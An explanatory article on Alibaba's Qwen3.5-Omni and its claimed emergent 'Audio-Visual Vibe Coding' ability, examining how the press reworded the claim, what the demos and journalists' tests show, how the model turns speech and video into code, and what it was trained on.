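# Qwen3.5-Omni writing code from spoken instructions and video without targeted training

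## What did Alibaba say Qwen3.5-Omni could do?

Qwen3.5-Omni is an AI model that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released on 30 March 2026. It takes in text, images, audio and video, and answers in text or speech. Alibaba's Qwen team, which builds the company's main family of AI models, announced many features with it, including speech recognition in 113 languages and dialects, voice cloning and web search. The team also reported that a person could hold a hand-drawn sketch up to a camera, explain aloud what the code should do, and get working code back. It named this Audio-Visual Vibe Coding and described it as an emergent ability.

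Some press reports made a stronger claim, that nobody had trained the model to do this. Developers usually train a model for a skill, so they know to test for it. If skills can also appear unplanned, developers may find them late or miss them, so it matters who claimed what.

### Language models, tokens and training

A language model is a mathematical function that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next piece is. To produce an answer, a program picks a likely piece, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Code is also text, so a model writes a web page the same way it writes a letter. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters or weights, and Qwen3.5-Omni has hundreds of billions of them, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, published in April 2026.

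The pieces are called tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of one. For sound and pictures, an extra component called an encoder produces tokens that the language model can use. In Qwen3.5-Omni, one audio token covers about 160 milliseconds, so each second of sound takes about 6.25 tokens. The model accepts up to about 256,000 tokens at once. Ten hours of audio take about 225,000, which roughly accounts for Alibaba's advertised limit of "more than 10 hours".

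A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio or video. An omnimodal model takes in all four directly. The older approach is a pipeline of separate tools, such as a speech transcriber that passes its text to a coding model. Qwen3.5-Omni has two parts. The Thinker takes in all the inputs and writes text, and the Talker turns that text into speech. Code is text, so the Thinker writes it.

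Developers train such a model in two phases. In pre-training, by far the larger phase, they run the model over huge collections of general data and adjust its weights to improve its predictions. In post-training, they shape how the model answers, using worked examples, the outputs of other models, and rewards for good responses. Either phase can include targeted training, which uses data or rewards made for one particular task. For writing code from speech and video, that data might be thousands of recordings of people describing an app to a camera, each paired with the finished code.

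Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist and co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025, about a year before the Qwen model appeared. He described telling a model what to build, accepting its changes without really reading them, and pasting error messages back in until the program worked. He also mentioned dictating his requests through a separate transcription tool so that he barely touched the keyboard. The Qwen team's version adds video and uses one model for everything. The team doesn't say whether the user reads the code, which was the original point of the phrase.

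### The release

Alibaba launched the model in three sizes, Plus, Flash and Light, according to the company statement reported in CnTechPost's *Alibaba unveils upgraded AI with video coding, voice cloning*. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* names and evaluates only Plus and Flash, so the team's observations about coding may not hold for Light, the smallest version.

Dogra (2026), in *Qwen3.5-Omni is here! Scaling up to a Native Omni-modal AGI*, says ordinary users could reach the model through the Qwen Chat website. It also lists two application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to the model over the internet. The "offline" interface handles single requests and files, and the "realtime" one handles live audio and video. The offline interface accepted text plus one other modality per request, so a user who wanted to show something and talk about it would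 presumably send a video with their speech on the soundtrack. The team also put public demos on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites where developers share models.

Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni. The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* notes that this broke with the company's usual practice, since it had released the weights of the previous omnimodal model, Qwen3-Omni, and of the Qwen3.5 models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5* had announced the first model of that series as open-weight. Outsiders could query Qwen3.5-Omni but could not examine its internals or retrain it, and they had to rely on the team's own account of what went into its training.

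The same article wrongly dates the release of the predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, to April 2025. The model came out in September 2025, when Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) described it in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*. The two releases were therefore six months apart rather than almost a year, which is relevant to what changed between them and whether the coding ability was among the changes.

Alibaba released the successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, after a similar interval, on 18 September 2026. It accepts a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen releases Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash with 1M-token context* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash* (2026) reports that its average score over 30 evaluations was more than 26% above that of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. On WildClawBench-MM, which covers audio-visual agent work, coding and long tasks, the gain was 36.5 points. By then Alibaba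 was presenting planning, tool use and finished creative work as the new model's main purpose.

The Qwen team's headline claim at the March launch was that the Plus version set a new state of the art on 215 audio and audio-visual "subtasks and benchmarks". According to The Decoder, 156 of these were translation tasks for particular languages, and another 51 tested speech recognition. Of the remaining eight, five covered audio and three covered sound and video together. The figure therefore had little to do with coding, since 207 of the 215 tests measured transcription or translation of speech. CnTechPost, however, described it as 215 top ratings in "highly complex tasks such as audio-visual analysis and reasoning". Dogra points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed ahead of the model on several audio-visual tests, including OmniGAIA, a test of tool use, by 68.9 to 57.2.

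### The claim and what became of it

News coverage changed the coding claim in a similar way. Abdullahi (2026), in *Qwen3.5-Omni Debuts as Alibaba's Most Advanced Multimodal AI Model Yet* for the trade site eWeek, quotes a line from Qwen and then goes beyond it. The Tech Revolutionist's *From prompt to prototype* (2026) is closer to advertising. The table compares their wording with the team's own.

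| Text | How it describes the ability | What it gives as the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as quoted by Abdullahi | "directly performing coding based on audio-visual instructions" | Nothing in the quoted line |
| *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, abstract | The same words | "we observed the emergence of a new capability in omnimodal models" |
| *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, introduction | "directly generates executable code from audio-visual instructions" | "an emergent capability" |
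| CnTechPost | Code "directly based on on-screen visual logic" | "emergent visual coding capabilities" |
| The Tech Revolutionist | "code by demonstration" | "native multimodal scaling" |
| The Decoder, article | Code "straight from spoken instructions and video content" | "The skill wasn't specifically trained" |
| The Decoder, headline | Code "from spoken instructions and video" | "without anyone training it to" |
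| Abdullahi, own text | Code from "watching a video and listening to spoken instructions" | "A new trick nobody programmed" |

The team's word "directly" rules out a pipeline. The team also writes in the introduction that the model can respond "without external orchestration", meaning without other software passing the work from tool to tool. The team uses "emergence" to report something it noticed. Researchers disagree about what the word should mean, and the team doesn't define it in the abstract or the introduction. Nor does the team say in either place that the training data contained no examples of the task, or that it avoided rewarding the model for doing it.

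The two passages also differ on how new the ability is. The abstract describes it as new "in omnimodal models", which reads as a claim about every such model from any company. The introduction makes the much smaller claim that Qwen3.5-Omni has the ability and Qwen3-Omni lacked it. It lists the coding alongside web search and function calling (the model's use of outside software), and labels only the coding "emergent".

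Alibaba announced Qwen3.5-Omni a few days or weeks before the technical report came out. The main announcement was a blog post titled "Qwen3.5-Omni: Scaling Up, Toward Native Omni-Modal AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba research group that includes the Qwen team, also ran a thread of ten posts on X. Yoonseo Lee, a reporter for the South Korean outlet Digital Today, reproduced the start of the first post, which introduces Audio-Visual Vibe Coding as "a standout feature". The AI news site Aigazine paraphrased the announcement as saying that a user describes an idea through the camera and gets back a website or a basic application. This is sales language about what a customer can do, with no explanation of how the model acquired the skill.

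The launch post probably didn't say in those words that the skill was untrained, though the evidence is indirect. The line that Abdullahi quotes from Qwen matches the later abstract almost word for word, so the team seems to have reused its launch wording in the technical report. Dogra, who went through the announcement feature by feature the day after the release, describes the coding demo but doesn't mention that the skill was untrained. The Decoder credits the Qwen team with saying that the ability appeared unexpectedly while the team scaled up omnimodal training. It then says that the skill "wasn't specifically trained", without quotation marks or attribution, which may be a paraphrase of the post or the journalist's own gloss on "emergent". It also calls the skill a byproduct of "native multimodal scaling", a phrase that The Tech Revolutionist uses too, which suggests that both were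 working from the same company material. The Tech Revolutionist's article is promotional and would likely have repeated an impressive claim about training, but it doesn't include one.

So "emergent" belongs to the Qwen team, and "not specifically trained" belongs, on this evidence, to the press.

The Decoder's headline then dropped the word "specifically", changing the meaning from "not specifically trained" to "without anyone training it to", which could lead readers to think the model picked up programming by itself. "Not specifically trained" could also describe a model that learned to code from text, learned to follow speech from recordings, and combined the two. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* is at least compatible with that reading, since it describes training in coding and separate training to make answers to spoken requests as good as answers to typed ones.

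Abdullahi writes that the developers had not "specifically" trained the model for the skill, but the heading above that text says more loosely that nobody programmed it. That is true of nearly everything a language model does, since developers train these models rather than coding their abilities by hand. Abdullahi also describes the model as pre-trained "from the ground up" on audio-visual data, but the team says training started from the existing weights of Qwen3.5, which could already write code.

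CnTechPost described the model as writing code from what is on the screen and left out the spoken instructions. A claim about vision alone is easier to meet, because a picture of a web page already contains most of what the code has to reproduce. A spoken request can ask for behaviour that no picture shows, such as what should happen when someone presses a button.

Some outlets were more careful but still drew large conclusions. gentic.news qualified the report of the new skill with "if substantiated", then said such a skill would be "a powerful validation" of Alibaba's unified architecture. That follows only if the unified design produced the skill. A model trained on similar examples, or a pipeline of ordinary tools, might produce the same web page.

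## What did the demonstrations and press tests show?

Alibaba showed Qwen3.5-Omni writing code from speech and video at least twice around the launch, once with a hand-drawn sketch and once with the game Snake. Two Chinese news outlets then tried it. Wallstreetcn published *Qwen3.5-Omni In-Depth Experience* (2026) the day after the release. The technology site Zhidx published the other account, which the business outlet 36Kr also carried.

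| Who ran it | What went in | What came out | Faults reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | A video of a hand-drawn interface sketch, with a spoken description of what it should do | A web page | None |
| Alibaba | A spoken description and a video clip | A working Snake game | None |
| Wallstreetcn | A crude app sketch held up to a camera, a spoken request, then several rounds of spoken changes | A web page written with React, a popular toolkit for building web interfaces | None |
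| Zhidx | A screen recording with spoken instructions | A prototype resembling the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, with correct links between pages | The tester added the pictures by hand and judged the result about 80% faithful |

### Alibaba's own demonstrations

Lee, relaying a report by the site Gigazine, describes the input to the sketch demo as a video in which someone shows a hand-drawn plan and explains the functions they want. So the model probably received a finished recording rather than live speech. This fits Qwen's statement, quoted by Abdullahi, that the feature is available through the offline interface, which handles files and single requests.

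The Tech Revolutionist lists a wider range of outputs, including user interfaces (the parts of a program that a person sees and clicks) for websites, apps and mini-games. An online shop also needs a product database, customer accounts and a way to take payments, and nobody describes the model building anything like that from a sketch. The article also presents the feature as a way to avoid writing "boilerplate", the routine code that programmers write repeatedly with few changes. This claim is more modest than the rest of the article, and "boilerplate" is probably a fair description of what a first page made from a sketch contains.

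The Decoder says the Snake game was made with Plus, the largest version of the model, but doesn't say what the video clip showed. The task was much easier if the clip showed someone playing Snake, because the model only had to copy a finished game. If the clip showed a drawing of the screen, all the movement and rules had to come from the spoken description or from what the model already knew.

The launch may have included a third coding demo. Dogra describes four launch videos, one about coding and the others about captions, interrupted conversation and control of the voice. In the coding video, Dogra writes, the model follows recorded technical instructions and helps in "generating or refining code". Dogra doesn't name the resulting program, so the video could show the sketch, the Snake game or something else. The Decoder describes two more demos that don't involve code, a scene-by-scene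 breakdown of a lion documentary and a table of violent moments in video games. Dogra, Lee and The Decoder mention no published prompts, source code or failed attempts in their accounts of the launch.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, which followed in April, mentions the coding ability in its abstract, introduction and conclusion, and introduces it with the word "remarkably". It gives no worked example, prompt, generated code or score for the ability. Its appendix lists speech recognition errors for each language, including Asturian and Kyrgyz. The team clearly could measure performance in detail, but chose not to do so, or not to publish the results, for the feature it called a new capability.

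The missing prompts matter because the offline interface accepts typed text alongside a video, so a demonstrator can type part of the request and speak the rest. *Audio-Visual Vibe Coding with Qwen3.5-Omni*, SitePoint's how-to guide for developers, recommends typing part of the request. Its sample request pairs a screen recording with a typed instruction to produce a single web file that includes every component, the layout, the styling and the behaviour. The guide treats spoken narration as optional but requires a typed system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role. Alibaba may well have used speech alone in its demos, but without the full request, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the result came from the speech and video.

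### Tests by journalists

Wallstreetcn gives the most detailed account of someone using the feature. An unnamed tester drew a deliberately crude app layout, held it up to the camera and asked aloud for complete React code that would run directly. The tester then dictated changes, asking the model to turn the navigation bar into a sidebar, double the size of the main button and round its corners, and uploaded replacement images with these requests. Later rounds added a dark theme, an animated progress bar and visible feedback for button presses. Wallstreetcn reports that the model kept earlier changes as it made new ones, and that the page went live after several rounds.

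The revisions are the most informative part of this test because the instruction to double the size of a button must have come from the tester's speech. The model also kept the earlier changes, which is an achievement because a model that rewrites the page for each request can easily lose them.

However, Wallstreetcn does not provide the code, the size of the model or the number of attempts. It quotes the opening request with an ellipsis in the middle, which may hide a longer description of what the app should do. It is also unclear whether the first version ran. Wallstreetcn writes early in the article that the model "directly generated runnable React code", but in the detailed account the page launches only after the rounds of changes, some of which could have repaired errors. But Wallstreetcn also contrasts the experience with the old one in which "AI generates code and you debug it yourself",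 which implies that the tester did no debugging.

The article is also very enthusiastic. The tester describes being "completely shocked" by the model, and Wallstreetcn reports no failures in its five trials, which ranged from a *Dune* trailer to a 50-minute press conference. It also calls the 215 benchmark results "third-party" tests, although the scores came from the Qwen team. The coding test probably happened much as described, because the account is specific. But Wallstreetcn might well have left a failed attempt out of such a favourable article, so the lack of reported failures is only weak evidence that there were none.

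A day after Wallstreetcn published its article, Abdullahi reported in eWeek that "in real-world tests" the model turned a rough sketch held up to a camera into a working React page, then updated the code as the user asked for larger buttons or a different layout. Abdullahi doesn't name the tester or claim that eWeek did the testing. These details closely match Wallstreetcn's test, so Abdullahi was most likely summarising it, though both outlets could have drawn on a demo from Alibaba. Either way, the two articles shouldn't count as evidence of two independent successes.

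Abdullahi's retelling also makes the result sound a little more impressive by describing the code as changing "in real time" while the user speaks. Wallstreetcn uses the word "simultaneously" in its heading for the test, but then describes a series of separate rounds.

Zhidx set the model a harder task, reproducing the Xiaohongshu (RedNote) app from a screen recording, and was more critical of the result. People use the app to scroll through a grid of pictures, open posts and visit each other's profiles. The model therefore had to work out which tap leads to which page, which a single still picture wouldn't show. Zhidx found that the links in the prototype were correct.

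The pictures are missing partly because the Thinker outputs only text. The code for a web page can only point to image files stored elsewhere, so somebody has to supply the photographs. The 80% figure is the tester's own judgement of the page after a manual repair, so it can't be read as a success rate or compared with a benchmark score. Xiaohongshu is also famous enough that its rough layout could have been in the model's training data. Some of the correct links may therefore have come from that data, or from conventions that most social apps share, rather than from the recording.

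Neither Decrypt nor SitePoint reported testing the model's coding. Decrypt timed the model against ChatGPT and described the coding feature without trying it. SitePoint's guide names Qwen3.5-Omni in its title, but its text and sample code use Qwen2.5-Omni, a model two generations older. It also credits the older model with features that the Qwen team introduced in Qwen3.5-Omni, such as ARIA, a technique for keeping generated speech in step with text. The guide repeatedly tells readers to check its model names and video formats, which suggests that nobody ran the code before publication. It shows no model output, so it isn't evidence of what either model can do.

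SitePoint advises developers to review the generated code for correctness, missing error handling and accessibility before they open it in a browser. Error handling is how a program responds to problems, such as a user typing letters into a phone number field. Accessibility includes whether a blind person's screen reader can make sense of the page. The demonstrations could have used such a review, because a page can look right on video even if several of its buttons do nothing. Wallstreetcn's account ends when the page goes live and doesn't mention checking error handling or accessibility.

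### What a demonstration can prove

A successful demonstration proves that the model can do the task at least once, with that input. Alibaba claimed that the ability exists, and one real success is enough to make that true. The tests by Wallstreetcn and Zhidx strengthen the case because the two outlets chose their own material, so Alibaba could not have rehearsed with it. Anyone with access to the model could also have tried the feature and reported that it didn't work at all.

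Demonstrations don't establish how often the model succeeds. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, a demonstrator who makes twenty attempts has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of recording at least one success. There is no evidence that Alibaba picked its demos this way, but viewers of a launch video couldn't tell if it had. Press tests can have a milder version of the same problem, because an outlet may leave a failed trial out of an article that has several successful ones to describe.

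A handful of successes is weak evidence of reliability, even if they weren't hand-picked. A model that works 37% of the time will still succeed three times in a row in about one case out of twenty. To rule out a success rate below 95% at the usual 5% threshold, a tester would need 59 successes in a row. The tasks would also have to be varied, because 59 successes on similar sketches would show only that the model is good with that kind of sketch.

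The tests also lack comparisons. In the published accounts, nobody gave another model the same recording, or typed out the same request to see whether the code got better or worse. An easy check would be to run the same video without sound. If the page came out the same, the spoken instructions had contributed nothing. Wallstreetcn's dictated revisions give some evidence on whether the speech affected the result, but Alibaba's demos, as described, don't.

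A demonstration also can't show that the model had no targeted training, since a model trained on similar examples could produce the same Snake game. Companies tend to show off the tasks their models do best, which may well be the ones closest to the training data. A polished demo is therefore, if anything, slight evidence of targeted training.

Snake is a particularly weak test. The player steers a line around a grid, the line grows when it reaches food, and the game ends when the line hits a wall or itself. Programming courses and tutorials often use it because a beginner can write it in about a hundred lines, and any large collection of public code will contain many versions. A model that recognized the word "snake" in the audio could ignore the rest of the description and the entire video and still produce a game that viewers would accept as correct.

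The same is largely true of simple web pages. A navigation bar, a large button and a progress bar are standard in React lessons. The running example in SitePoint's guide, a to-do list, is also common in tutorials. For tasks like these, the model needs only a few cues from the recording and can fill in the rest from code it has seen before.

The demonstrations still have some value, because the model had to pick the right cues out of sound and pictures and act on them in code, which is the ability Alibaba claimed. Many people who would use this feature want ordinary pages, so it could be useful to them even if it failed on anything unusual. But the familiar examples don't show how closely the model can follow instructions that depart from the standard version of a program.

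A better test would use a request that the model couldn't fulfill from memory. For example, a user might ask aloud for a Snake game in which the snake gets shorter with each piece of food, and trace the walls by finger in the video. The model would need both the speech and the video to get the game right. Wallstreetcn's test comes closest to this among the published ones, because its sketch and its dictated changes each contained details that the other lacked.

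When Alibaba released the successor model, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, in September 2026, it offered evidence that was easier to check. According to 凤凰网, the new model spent 12 hours improving a small, older Qwen model's recognition of Sichuan dialect, and cut the share of wrongly transcribed characters from 25.79% to 15.30%. Another team could try to reproduce this result because it has a starting point, a time limit and a measured outcome. But it is a single result chosen by the company, and the task was not to write code from a spoken and filmed request.

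## How does the model turn speech and video into code?

Suppose someone draws a kitchen timer app on paper, with three unlabelled boxes for buttons, and films the drawing for 60 seconds while pointing at each box and saying what it should do. Qwen3.5-Omni receives this as one video file with speech on the soundtrack. Software first converts the sound and the pictures into tokens separately. Alibaba hasn't published a worked example like this, so most of the token counts below are derived from its published settings.

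### Sound

A digital recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, the software resamples the soundtrack to 16,000 measurements a second, or 960,000 for the minute. It then converts them into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at different pitches over time. It measures the energy in 128 frequency bands across a 25-millisecond window, moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and repeats. The bands follow the mel scale, so they are narrower at low pitches, where human hearing is more precise. The minute of speech becomes 6,000 columns of 128 numbers.

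The audio encoder, called AuT (Audio Transformer), compresses these columns. Four blocks of filters shorten the sequence 16-fold, so each token covers 160 milliseconds and the minute becomes 375 tokens. At an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute, a word takes two or three tokens. Attention layers then adjust each token using information from other tokens, which helps because many speech sounds are ambiguous on their own. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, *Qwen-Omni*, lists 12.5 tokens a second for the previous generation, so the same minute would have taken 750.

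An audio token is a long list of numbers in the same format that the Thinker uses internally for text. The model looks up the list for a typed word in a table, while the encoder computes the lists for speech from the sound. The Thinker can therefore process text and speech in one sequence without first transcribing the speech. Audio tokens can also carry information that a transcript would leave out, such as a pause or a stressed word.

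### Pictures

Video frames take up far more of the model's capacity than speech. Qwen3.5-Omni uses the vision encoder from Qwen3.5, which the team lists as SigLIP2, a design from Google researchers. The encoder divides each frame into a grid of squares and produces a list of numbers for each square.

Alibaba Cloud publishes its formula for billing video, which shows roughly what the model receives. The formula takes two frames a second and counts one token for every 32 by 32 pixels, up to a default maximum of 640 tokens per frame. A 720p frame, at 1280 by 720 pixels, would exceed the maximum, so the software shrinks it to 1056 by 576. That gives a grid of 33 by 18 squares, or 594 tokens. The formula counts two frames as one, which suggests that the encoder merges each pair into one set of tokens. If so, the model receives 594 tokens for each second of video and 35,642 for a minute, including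 two that the formula adds at the end.

About 99% of the input is therefore pictures, mostly of a sheet of paper that barely changes. A still photo takes at most about 1,280 tokens by default, so a photo of the sketch plus the recorded speech would fit in under 1,700, less than a twentieth of the video's total. At launch, the interface for files didn't allow a photo and a recording in one request, but the current version does. If the boxes had clear labels and the speaker used them, the photo and recording would probably work just as well as the video. The video's extra 34,000 or so tokens are useful mainly for showing the speaker's hand.

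### Matching words to pictures

At second 14, the person in the example puts a finger on the left-hand box and says "this one starts the countdown". The model has to connect the words with the gesture to know which box should start the countdown, so the tokens need to carry information about time.

The first method gives every token a position. Qwen3.5-Omni inherits TM-RoPE, a version of rotary position embedding that covers time as well as place. Each picture token has three position numbers, for time, height and width. Each audio token has one, for time, which goes up by one every 160 milliseconds. Video frames use the same clock, so the frame at second 14 and the word "this" spoken then both get a time position of about 88.

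The model uses these position numbers when it calculates attention, which determines how much each token draws on each earlier one. For each pair of tokens, the model multiplies two lists of numbers, one from each token, to get a match score. Before this multiplication, rotary embedding rotates each list by an angle proportional to its token's position. If the two tokens have positions *m* and *n*, the rotation affects their score only through the difference, *m* − *n*. The model can therefore learn a rule such as "look at what was on screen when this word was spoken" that works the same way at second 14 and at second 50.

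The Qwen team found two drawbacks in tying position numbers directly to clock time. In long videos, the numbers became large and widely spaced, which made it harder for the model to connect distant events. The method also required training data spread evenly across many frame rates, which is expensive to build. The team therefore also writes the time in seconds, as ordinary text, before each slice of video, and inserts written timestamps at random intervals in audio. These timestamps take up some extra tokens, but the team reports that they help the model track time more precisely.

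The team doesn't explain how the model divides timekeeping between position numbers and written timestamps. It criticises position numbers based on absolute time, then describes the new model's time positions as "explicitly anchored to absolute time". Most likely the model uses both, and the written timestamps make up for the position numbers' weakness in long recordings.

Once the streams are aligned, the Thinker processes them as one sequence of alternating picture and audio tokens. When it reaches the tokens for "this one", its attention layers can give extra weight to the picture tokens from the same moment, especially those for the squares around the fingertip. The height and width positions of those squares indicate where they are on the page. When the Thinker later writes the code for the left-hand button, it can use both the box and the spoken words.

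The design allows this, but nobody outside Alibaba can examine the weights to check that the model works this way. The closest published measurement is probably Qualcomm IVD, a test in which people ask questions aloud about what a camera is showing. In a Qwen chart that The Decoder reproduces, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scores 68.5 on it, against 66.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So the model can often link speech to pictures, but fails fairly often too. In the timer example, a wrong link would attach the countdown to the wrong button.

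The person in the example also doesn't need to type anything. Qwen's instructions for the predecessor, Qwen3-Omni, already included a sample request containing only a video with its soundtrack. A setting in that model's software determines whether the model receives the soundtrack or just the silent pictures.

### Writing the code

The Thinker writes the page one token at a time, like any other text. Its vocabulary has about 250,000 tokens built from bytes, the basic units of computer text, so it can write any bracket, symbol or variable name.

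Each new piece of code depends on the sketch, the speech and all the code so far. Suppose the Thinker has written a button with the internal name "start". Later, it has to write the instruction that runs when someone presses the button. That instruction must use exactly the same name, or pressing the button will do nothing. The Thinker can get the name from its earlier output, the button's position from the picture tokens and the button's purpose from the audio tokens.

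The Thinker has little opportunity to plan. Alibaba Cloud lists "deep thinking", a mode in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as unsupported in Qwen3.5-Omni, though the successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, has it. Unless the user asks for a plan first, Qwen3.5-Omni may start writing the page's opening lines almost immediately, and it can't change them later in the same answer. The design also has no component that runs the code, so the model gets error messages only if the user supplies them.

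Writing code doesn't require the Talker, which produces speech. Developers can request text output only. Qwen says that in Qwen3-Omni, switching off the Talker saves about 10 gigabytes of GPU memory, and requesting only text makes text replies faster.

### How long it takes

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* says the Plus version takes 651 milliseconds to produce the first sound of a spoken reply when given video input. This figure is of little use to a programmer, because a long piece of code takes time mainly as the Thinker produces its tokens one after another.

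The team gives a theoretical speed of 54 tokens a second for Plus with video input. At that speed, a simple web page of 3,000 tokens would take about 56 seconds, roughly as long as the video of the sketch. The smaller Flash version, at 171 tokens a second, would need about 18 seconds. When Plus handles four requests at once, each token takes 26.9 milliseconds instead of 18.5, so the page would take about 81 seconds.

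These times don't include uploading the file or reading it. The team reports a 377-millisecond wait for the first text token from Plus with video input, but not the length of the video. A clip of 36,000 tokens could easily take longer. In a live conversation, the encoders pass on their output in chunks, so the Thinker can start processing the input while the user is still talking. This helps less with an uploaded file, because the whole minute arrives at once.

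### How much fits

The model accepts up to 262,144 tokens, advertised as 256,000. The table shows how much of this limit the timer request uses. All the figures in it are calculated, using assumed values for the length of the page and the size of a written timestamp.

| Part | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 60 seconds × 6.25 | 375 |
| Pictures | 60 pairs of frames × 594, plus 2 | 35,642 |
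| Written timestamps | 60 × about 6 | about 360 |
| Finished page | Assumed length | 3,000 |
| Total | | about 39,400 |

The total is about 15% of the limit, which leaves room for corrections. If the user dictates a ten-second correction and the model rewrites the whole page, the round adds a little over 3,000 tokens, so about 70 such rounds would fit. If the user films a new one-minute video for each correction, only six requests would fit, including the first.

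The model may not make good use of everything that fits within the limit. On AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 57.0, compared with 62.0 for Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct, the team's text-and-image baseline model. The gap was much smaller on LongBench v2, another long-document test, where they scored 59.6 and 60.2 respectively. Both tests use text, so neither measures how well the model remembers the start of a long video.

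The advertised ten hours of audio would fit in the model's context window with about 37,000 tokens to spare, but Alibaba's service limits files to three hours of audio or one hour of video. These limits already appear in a Japanese edition of Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, *Qwen-Omni*, dated the day after the launch.

The team advertises a capacity of 400 seconds of 720p video at one frame a second. This limit probably comes from the billing formula, which caps the visual part of a video at 180,224 tokens, rather than from the full context. A full-size 720p frame contains 900 squares of 32 by 32 pixels, which works out at 450 tokens per frame if two frames share a set of tokens, so 400 frames would take 180,000. If the video filled the whole context instead, each frame could take at most about 650 tokens, after setting aside 2,500 for the sound.

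The service can accept an hour of video because it lowers the quality to stay under the cap. For 720p video, it shrinks frames further in clips longer than about five minutes. It also takes no more than 2,048 frames, so the gaps between frames widen in clips longer than 17 minutes. In an hour-long recording, the model would get one frame every 1.8 seconds, at 544 by 288 pixels. Large boxes in a sketch would still be visible at that size, but handwritten labels might be unreadable. For detailed analysis, Alibaba Cloud recommends clips of two minutes or less and a much larger maximum frame size, equal to full HD.

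### Keeping long inputs affordable

Even the one-minute clip is long compared with a typed request. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation grows much faster than the input. For 36,000 tokens, this means about 650 million comparisons in each attention layer. A full context is about seven times as long but needs 53 times as many comparisons. The model also has to store information about every token and read it back from memory for each new token it writes.

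Qwen3.5-Omni reduces this computation with a hybrid design. Some layers use a module called Gated Delta Net, which updates a fixed-size summary as each token comes in, so these layers do the same amount of work per token however long the recording is. A fixed-size summary can't preserve every detail, so hybrid models also keep some layers of ordinary attention, which can retrieve information from a particular word or square.

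The mixture-of-experts design also reduces computation. It splits parts of the network into many smaller sections, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. According to The Decoder, the largest Qwen3.5 text model has 397 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion, or about 4%, for any one token. The Qwen team hasn't published the equivalent figures for Qwen3.5-Omni.

### What the model can miss

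The encoder receives continuous sound but only separate frames of video, so the model has no direct information about what happened between frames. The size of these gaps isn't entirely clear. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes a "dynamic frame rate", chosen to preserve as much of the video as possible while keeping it aligned with the sound, but gives no rule for setting it. The 400-second limit assumes one frame a second, while the billing formula uses two. MaxText, Google's open-source library for training language models, also samples two frames a second by default for Qwen3-Omni. These figures don't necessarily conflict, since a model can support many frame rates while the service uses two a second as its standard.

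For the timer sketch, two frames a second should usually be enough, because the drawing stays still and a finger that rests on a box for a second appears in two frames. But if the person tapped all three boxes within a second while saying "this, this and this", at least one tap would fall between frames, and the model would have to guess the missing box from the path of the hand.

Screen recordings are harder, because software often responds to a click with a very brief change. If a button lights up for 100 milliseconds and the model gets a frame every 500, the chance that any frame shows it is 20%. At one frame a second, the chance falls to 10%. The model could see the page before and after the click, but not which button the user pressed. The visible cursor may help, and so may a narrator who says what they are pressing.

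Fast movement causes a similar problem. In a game of Snake where the snake moves eight squares a second, it travels four squares between frames. Two quick turns could happen in that time without appearing in either frame. The model could still write a working game from the usual rules, but it might miss an unusual rule that showed only in the movement.

Alibaba has since raised the frame rate it recommends for fast-changing video. Alibaba Cloud says the successor, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, gives stable results at up to 15 frames a second, and warns that higher rates cost more. At 15 frames a second, a frame arrives every 67 milliseconds, so the 100-millisecond flash would always appear in at least one. But with frames the same size as in the timer example, one minute of video would take about 267,000 tokens, more than Qwen3.5-Omni can accept.

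## What had the model been trained on?

Qwen3.5-Omni started from the weights of Qwen3.5, which the Qwen team trained further so the model could also take in sound. The team has described each stage of this training, usually in a paragraph, but has published almost nothing about the individual examples. Outsiders can therefore tell which parts of the coding skill the model was trained on, but not whether it was trained on the whole task of writing code from spoken instructions and video.

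### What Qwen3.5 could already do

Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.5 on 16 February, six weeks before Qwen3.5-Omni. According to the announcement, the model can turn hand-drawn interface sketches into working front-end code, the part of a website or app that runs on the user's screen. Alibaba's launch demo for Qwen3.5-Omni also used a hand-drawn sketch. If the person with the kitchen timer drawing had photographed it and typed out what each button should do, Qwen3.5 could probably have written the page. The main new feature of the Qwen3.5-Omni demo was that the model received the drawing as video and the description as speech.

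Qwen3.5 had learned to program during pre-training. Alibaba Cloud reported that the base model, before any post-training, scored 79.3 on EvalPlus, a test of short Python programs, and 79.4 on MultiPL-E, which has similar problems in many programming languages. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* doesn't say whether Qwen3.5-Omni started from this base model or from the post-trained version, but both could write code. The later training on sound and video reduced this skill only slightly. On LiveCodeBench, a test of typed programming problems, Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 65.6, against 67.1 for Qwen3.5-Plus-Instruct.

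It is less clear how Qwen3.5 learned to write code from sketches. Alibaba Cloud says its pre-training combined text and pictures from an early stage and used more visual and video data than before. It credits most of the later gains to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The team says it scaled up "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive", which presumably included writing code from sketches, since the company advertised that ability. But the team also says it preferred difficult, general tasks to narrow categories of request, so it may not have created a separate task for sketches.

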